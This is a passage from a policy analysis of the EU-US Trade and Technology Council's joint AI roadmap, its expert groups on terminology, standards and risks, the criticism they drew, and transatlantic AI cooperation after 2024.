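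The G7 process moved faster, and had produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers by the TTC's next ministerial meeting on 30 January 2024. The European Commission's factsheet *EU-US Trade and Technology Council (2021-2024)* (2024) counts the code among the TTC's milestones and says the first discussions took place there. The TTC may deserve some credit for the code, but the code does not replace a catalogue of risks or a way of testing for them.

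Joint testing of generative AI nearly returned to the agenda in spring 2024. *EU-US to announce 6G vision, cooperation on AI at TTC summit* (Kroet, 2024) described draft conclusions for the Leuven meeting that included work towards a common framework for evaluating generative AI models. The final statement contains no such commitment, and its passage on AI does not use the term "generative AI". Instead, ministers announced a dialogue between the European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, with exchanges on benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends. These subjects overlap heavily with the risk group's, so ministers may have been moving the group's work to the new offices.

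### The progress reports of 2024

AI governance took up much of the January meeting in Washington, according to Agence Europe's *EU hopes to maintain EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2024), but the official accounts contain little about the expert groups. In a White House summary (2024), the American co-chairs "noted progress" through the roadmap but named no product. In its press release, preserved in CDE Almería's *EU and US take stock of trade and technology cooperation*, the Commission welcomed the G7 principles and code but did not mention the roadmap.

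In April, ministers in Leuven named one finished product of the roadmap, the updated list of terms. They said the new dialogue would contribute to "making progress with the implementation" of the roadmap, so they evidently considered it unfinished. They did not mention the mapping of standards they had reported ten months earlier. In its summary of the meeting, the European Commission presented the dialogue as the new result on AI.

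The Commission's factsheet, which carries the date of the Leuven meeting, mentions the adoption of the roadmap in December 2022 but nothing the three groups produced afterwards. This is weak evidence that the standards and risk groups produced nothing, because the factsheet also omits the list of terms, which does exist.

The Commission's online list of Working Group 1 documents is similarly incomplete. Its only official item on the AI roadmap is the one-page report on the stakeholder event. The list also includes workshop reports on digital identity and plastics recycling, and position papers from companies and campaigners. The Commission published the second edition of the terms on a different website, so it could have put other documents elsewhere too. Even somebody following the working group had to ask, on its European Commission community page, when the next meeting was and where to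 find the minutes of the last one.

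## Did the work bring the two sides closer, and what remains of it?

The expert groups gave EU and US officials a partly shared vocabulary for AI, but there is little sign that the groups brought the two sides' rules or technical standards closer. The Council's ministers last met in April 2024, and by November 2026 outside researchers were describing it as no longer active. Neither side appears to have formally closed the Council or the groups.

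### The case for the roadmap

Supporters of the Joint Roadmap hoped to catch differences early, while they were easy to fix. Suppose a company sells a program for screening job applicants in both markets. If a European committee and an American one choose different ways to measure how often the program rejects qualified people, the company has to run two sets of tests and keep separate records for each. Officials who notice the difference while both texts are drafts can raise it in a few meetings. Once the committees have published, fixing it means reopening a finished standard, which companies that have built their tests around it may resist.

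Omaar defended the plan on similar grounds in *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps*, a commentary published on the website of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in the week of the December 2022 ministerial meeting. Omaar argued that the two sides were trying to make their separate policies work together, not to harmonise regulation, and that this required a shared understanding of terms such as "risk" and "bias".

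Omaar called the work on standards a "key litmus test" of whether the TTC could deliver anything meaningful, and had some doubts about the European side. According to a 2022 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, Europe had excluded experts from foreign firms that had contributed to European standard-setting for years. Cooperation would therefore have meant changing who could take part in standard-setting as well as exchanging information.

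*Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance* (Jeanmaire, 2023) was also favourable. The December meeting had avoided the worst trade disputes, including the one over American subsidies for electric cars. The EU's internal market commissioner, Thierry Breton, stayed away because the agenda left too little time for these disputes. Jeanmaire thought avoiding them had helped the AI work, because officials could make progress on a subject that was not yet in dispute. Jeanmaire considered standards most important because they would largely determine how the EU's AI rules applied in practice. Jeanmaire also saw promise in forecasting risks, since governments had done little to prepare for crises that AI might cause in finance or cybersecurity.

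Omaar and Jeanmaire both wrote before ministers announced the launch of the groups in May 2023, so they were judging a plan. Jeanmaire described the shared repository as already launched, although the roadmap had only proposed it. By Omaar's test, the result is disappointing so far, because ministers never publicly named an AI standard the two sides had chosen for cooperation.

### The consumer organisations' objections

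In February 2023, also before the launch, consumer organisations published a paper expressing "major concerns" about the roadmap. But they valued voluntary cooperation between regulators and found the proposed risk tracker interesting, because it could help authorities identify dangerous uses early and, in extreme cases, take a product off the market.

The organisations objected mainly because they wanted domestic legislators to define terms such as "bias" under public scrutiny. If officials in a trade forum defined the term before the AI Act was finished, legislators might inherit a definition too narrow to cover every kind of discrimination that EU law addresses. The same could happen with bills before the US Congress. The organisations also warned that aligning the two systems could weaken consumer protection on both sides.

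The organisations also objected that the roadmap did not specify who should evaluate AI systems. A company that assesses its own product has an interest in passing it, so they wanted independent third parties to test at least the higher-risk systems.

On standards, they argued that industry had too many seats on the committees and consumers too few, and that technical committees should not decide what counts as discrimination. They also disliked the roadmap's reliance on World Trade Organization principles, under which technical rules should not create "unnecessary obstacles to trade". Governments have often struggled to prove that a measure is necessary in this sense. This last concern seems overstated, because the EU and the United States are both WTO members and had to follow its rules regardless of what the roadmap said.

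The paper made several recommendations that can be compared with the later public record.

| Recommendation, February 2023 | Public record since then |
|---|---|
| Disclose who sits in the groups | A list for the terminology group only, in April 2024 |
| Give industry, civil society and academia equal representation if outsiders join | No consumer organisation or company among the six listed experts |
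| Consult civil society whenever officials draft a key document | A four-week public call on the list of terms in autumn 2023 |
| Leave key definitions to legislators | "Risk" and "harm" left undefined, but "safety" and "bias" defined |
| Choose metrics for the repository carefully, favouring peer-reviewed work | No criteria or repository found |
| Have independent third parties test AI systems | No joint tests found |

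The usual reply to the democratic objection is that the experts disclaimed full harmonisation and avoided pending legislation. This reply is mostly sound, since the groups could not bind a court or a parliament, and the terminology group set aside 41 terms to avoid interfering with lawmakers. But that group did define "bias", the example the consumer organisations had used, in May 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation, though there is no sign that this narrowed the Act. The reply also doesn't address the complaint about secrecy, which Jeanmaire shared. Officials could have published the names and work plans of all three groups without affecting any law.

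### Too weak and too late?

Policy analysts had the opposite worry, that the groups would have too little influence. In *The US-EU Trade and Technology Council*, a paper of 20 April 2023 for the European Policy Centre and the Atlantic Council, Rodríguez and Burwell called the roadmap a "remarkable effort" to reconcile two regulatory cultures. But they thought it might have come too late, because EU member states had already adopted their position on the AI Act. Rodríguez and Burwell expected the Act to determine in practice what "risk" meant, whatever the experts agreed. They also noted that the roadmap contained praise for cooperation on standards but did not commit either side to anything.

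They saw a wider dilemma for the TTC, which worked best on subjects that required no change in domestic law, while businesses and other outsiders mostly wanted it to deal with those laws. Jeanmaire similarly wrote that the Council's non-binding form made negotiation quicker and more flexible but limited the effect of anything agreed.

Omaar's distinction between harmonising rules and making them interoperable answers part of this objection. A European inspector and an American company following voluntary guidance can use the same robustness test, even if only the inspector has a legal reason to run it. Rodríguez and Burwell agreed, and considered joint work on standards "particularly promising" despite the different legal approaches. Useful cooperation was therefore still possible, but its benefits depended heavily on shared tests and standards, the part of the plan with the fewest public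 results.

The experts' caution about legislation also made this problem worse. The terminology group left the definition of "risk" to the legislators, which avoided the conflict that consumer organisations feared but confirmed Rodríguez and Burwell's prediction about who would define the word. The group could hardly have satisfied both sets of critics while the Act was still being negotiated.

The work also risked duplicating efforts elsewhere. The G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, all had AI projects under way. Jeanmaire thought the TTC complemented the OECD and similar forums by giving the two sides a direct channel. Ministers took the same view in Leuven in April 2024. According to the White House text, they promised to coordinate their contributions to all three bodies and to the G20 and the United Nations.

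How convincing this is depends on the task. The terminology group adopted the OECD's definition of "AI system" instead of writing a rival one, and its glossary served a different purpose from the treaty on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe was negotiating at the time. The case for a separate repository was weaker, since the OECD already ran a catalogue of tools with NIST and the Commission as partners. A comparison of EU and US participation in standards committees would have duplicated very little, but unfortunately officials did not make it public.

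Later assessments mainly covered the TTC as a whole. In 2024, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy?* found that the Council had mostly failed to produce groundbreaking results, but valued it as a link between senior politicians and between their working-level teams. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, published on 6 March 2025 by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, credited the Council with unifying the two sides' approaches to AI terminology. "Unifying" is too strong, because the compilers of the terminology list accepted that the two sides might sometimes need different definitions. The personal contacts may have mattered more than the documents, but outsiders have no good way to measure them.

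### The dialogue agreed in April 2024

At the Leuven meeting, the European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute committed to setting up a dialogue. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the institute was a body within NIST that studied and tested advanced AI. Their leaders had already briefed one another on their mandates. The dialogue was to encourage scientists attached to the two institutions to share information on topics such as benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends.

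These topics closely match the risk group's task, and ministers tied the dialogue to the roadmap, which they described as essential for limiting divergence between the two systems. But they expected the risk group to produce a tracker and testing methods that others could use, while the two institutions only had to exchange information. The Leuven text does not set a timetable for the dialogue or require it to publish anything, and ministers did not say that it replaced the risk group.

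The arrangement had a clear advantage in that both institutions had staff whose regular job was to understand advanced AI, but it depended on their missions staying roughly compatible. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included guarding against what the administration considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This made a partnership with the EU's AI regulator more awkward, though it would not prevent scientists from comparing benchmarks. It is unclear whether the dialogue held any meetings after April 2024 or whether the renamed centre took it over.

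### The Council after Leuven

The TTC's future was uncertain even before Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election. Barfield (2024) reported in *The Trade and Technology Council* that US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo used the fifth ministerial meeting, in January 2024, to urge business and civil society groups to "demand" that the next administration continue it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Secretary of State Antony Blinken called the April meeting the "capstone TTC". The Service said it was unclear whether the next administration would want to keep the Council.

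No seventh meeting followed on schedule. In March 2025 PISM noted that ministers should have met at least once in late 2024 or early 2025. It thought the US government would most likely ignore the format until it stopped operating in practice. PISM doubted that the administration would take the time to abolish the Council formally, which would require a step such as one side officially ending the cooperation. Some Democrats shared the scepticism of Trump's supporters and had complained that the Council was inefficient, and observers had expected a review if Kamala Harris won.

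PISM's prediction has held up well. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 18 November 2026) described the Council with the United States as "no longer active". The format has survived in the EU's Trade and Technology Council with India, which the two sides still use to organise their discussions of AI. There is no public record of the three expert groups meeting after April 2024, and no public announcement that they were disbanded. Officials may simply have stopped convening them.

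The two governments have continued to talk, but about different things. On 21 August 2025 they agreed a trade framework, published in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025). It covers AI only as hardware. The EU intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres, and to adopt security requirements in line with US ones so that the technology does not leak to "destinations of concern". The statement does not mention the TTC, the Joint Roadmap or trustworthy AI. It includes a commitment to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", whereas the roadmap treated differences in regulation as something to respect.

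On 1 April 2026 the Commission said it was in talks with Washington about a new dialogue on digital technologies and markets, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue to strengthen cooperation*. The two sides were in dispute over EU digital rules and the large fines imposed under them on American companies. The Star's *EU, US to tackle digital frictions through talks* (2026) reported that the EU would make no concessions on the rules. On 30 April Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, told Euronews (2026) that Brussels had agreed to open the dialogue. It is unclear whether it has met since. In November Blablová and colleagues still referred only to the talks announced in April.

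This forum would not obviously revive the groups' work, since it deals with friction over digital regulation rather than the measurement of AI risks. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (9 April 2026), Calcara judged a grand transatlantic agreement on AI unfeasible for now and recommended regular policy dialogue and joint risk assessments instead. This is close to what the risk group was meant to do, though the paper is mainly about security and export controls. The paper also shows that the trouble began before Trump returned to office, since the Biden administration's restrictions on AI chip exports had put several EU countries, including Poland and Portugal, under stricter licensing than others.

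Access to American models has since become another source of tension, one that a shared glossary does little to ease. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, called on 17 June 2026 for the two sides to be "strong partners" in AI, after US authorities had forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models on national security grounds.

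On 28 August 2026, Scott (2026) argued in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* that the two sides were gradually moving closer on AI governance even as trust between them collapsed, and that political rhetoric was hampering work on "nominally apolitical topics". Technical cooperation on AI would be one such topic. On 2 September, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, played down the regulatory differences, according to Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules, says EU tech chief* (2026). The expert groups have shown no public activity since 2024, so any convergence since then is hard to credit to them.

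EU trade ministers still meet their American counterpart. On 30 November 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, joined them by video to discuss transatlantic trade. The short summary in the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026) mentions neither AI nor the TTC.

### Where the work on standards and risks takes place now

The August 2025 trade statement contains the most direct successor to the standards work. The two sides committed to "enhance opportunities for technical cooperation" between standards organisations based in the EU and the United States, which would identify and develop standards in sectors of mutual interest. Unlike the roadmap, the statement leaves this work to the organisations and gives government experts no particular role. It singles out cars, for which the two sides intend to recognise each other's standards, but does not name AI as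 one of the sectors.

The specialist bodies that wrote AI standards before the TTC existed still write them. In Europe, JTC 21, a joint technical committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for standards to support the AI Act. Internationally, the main committee is SC 42, which ISO runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission. American and European experts can meet there through their national standards bodies, whether or not the TTC is working. American companies' access to the European committee is a more sensitive issue, and no TTC group remains to deal with Omaar's complaint about the exclusion of foreign experts.

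The EU also monitors AI risks through its own institutions. The AI Office presented a review of technological developments at a meeting of the AI Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026, covering AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This resembles part of the risk group's task, but without US participation.

EU officials are looking to larger forums for international agreement. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (6 October 2026), Uuk relayed a report that Virkkunen would keep seeking an international deal on AI security despite US resistance, and that talks were under way in the G7 and elsewhere. Virkkunen also called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. Uuk added that the EU supports a plan by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, to create an international monitor for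 AI safety.
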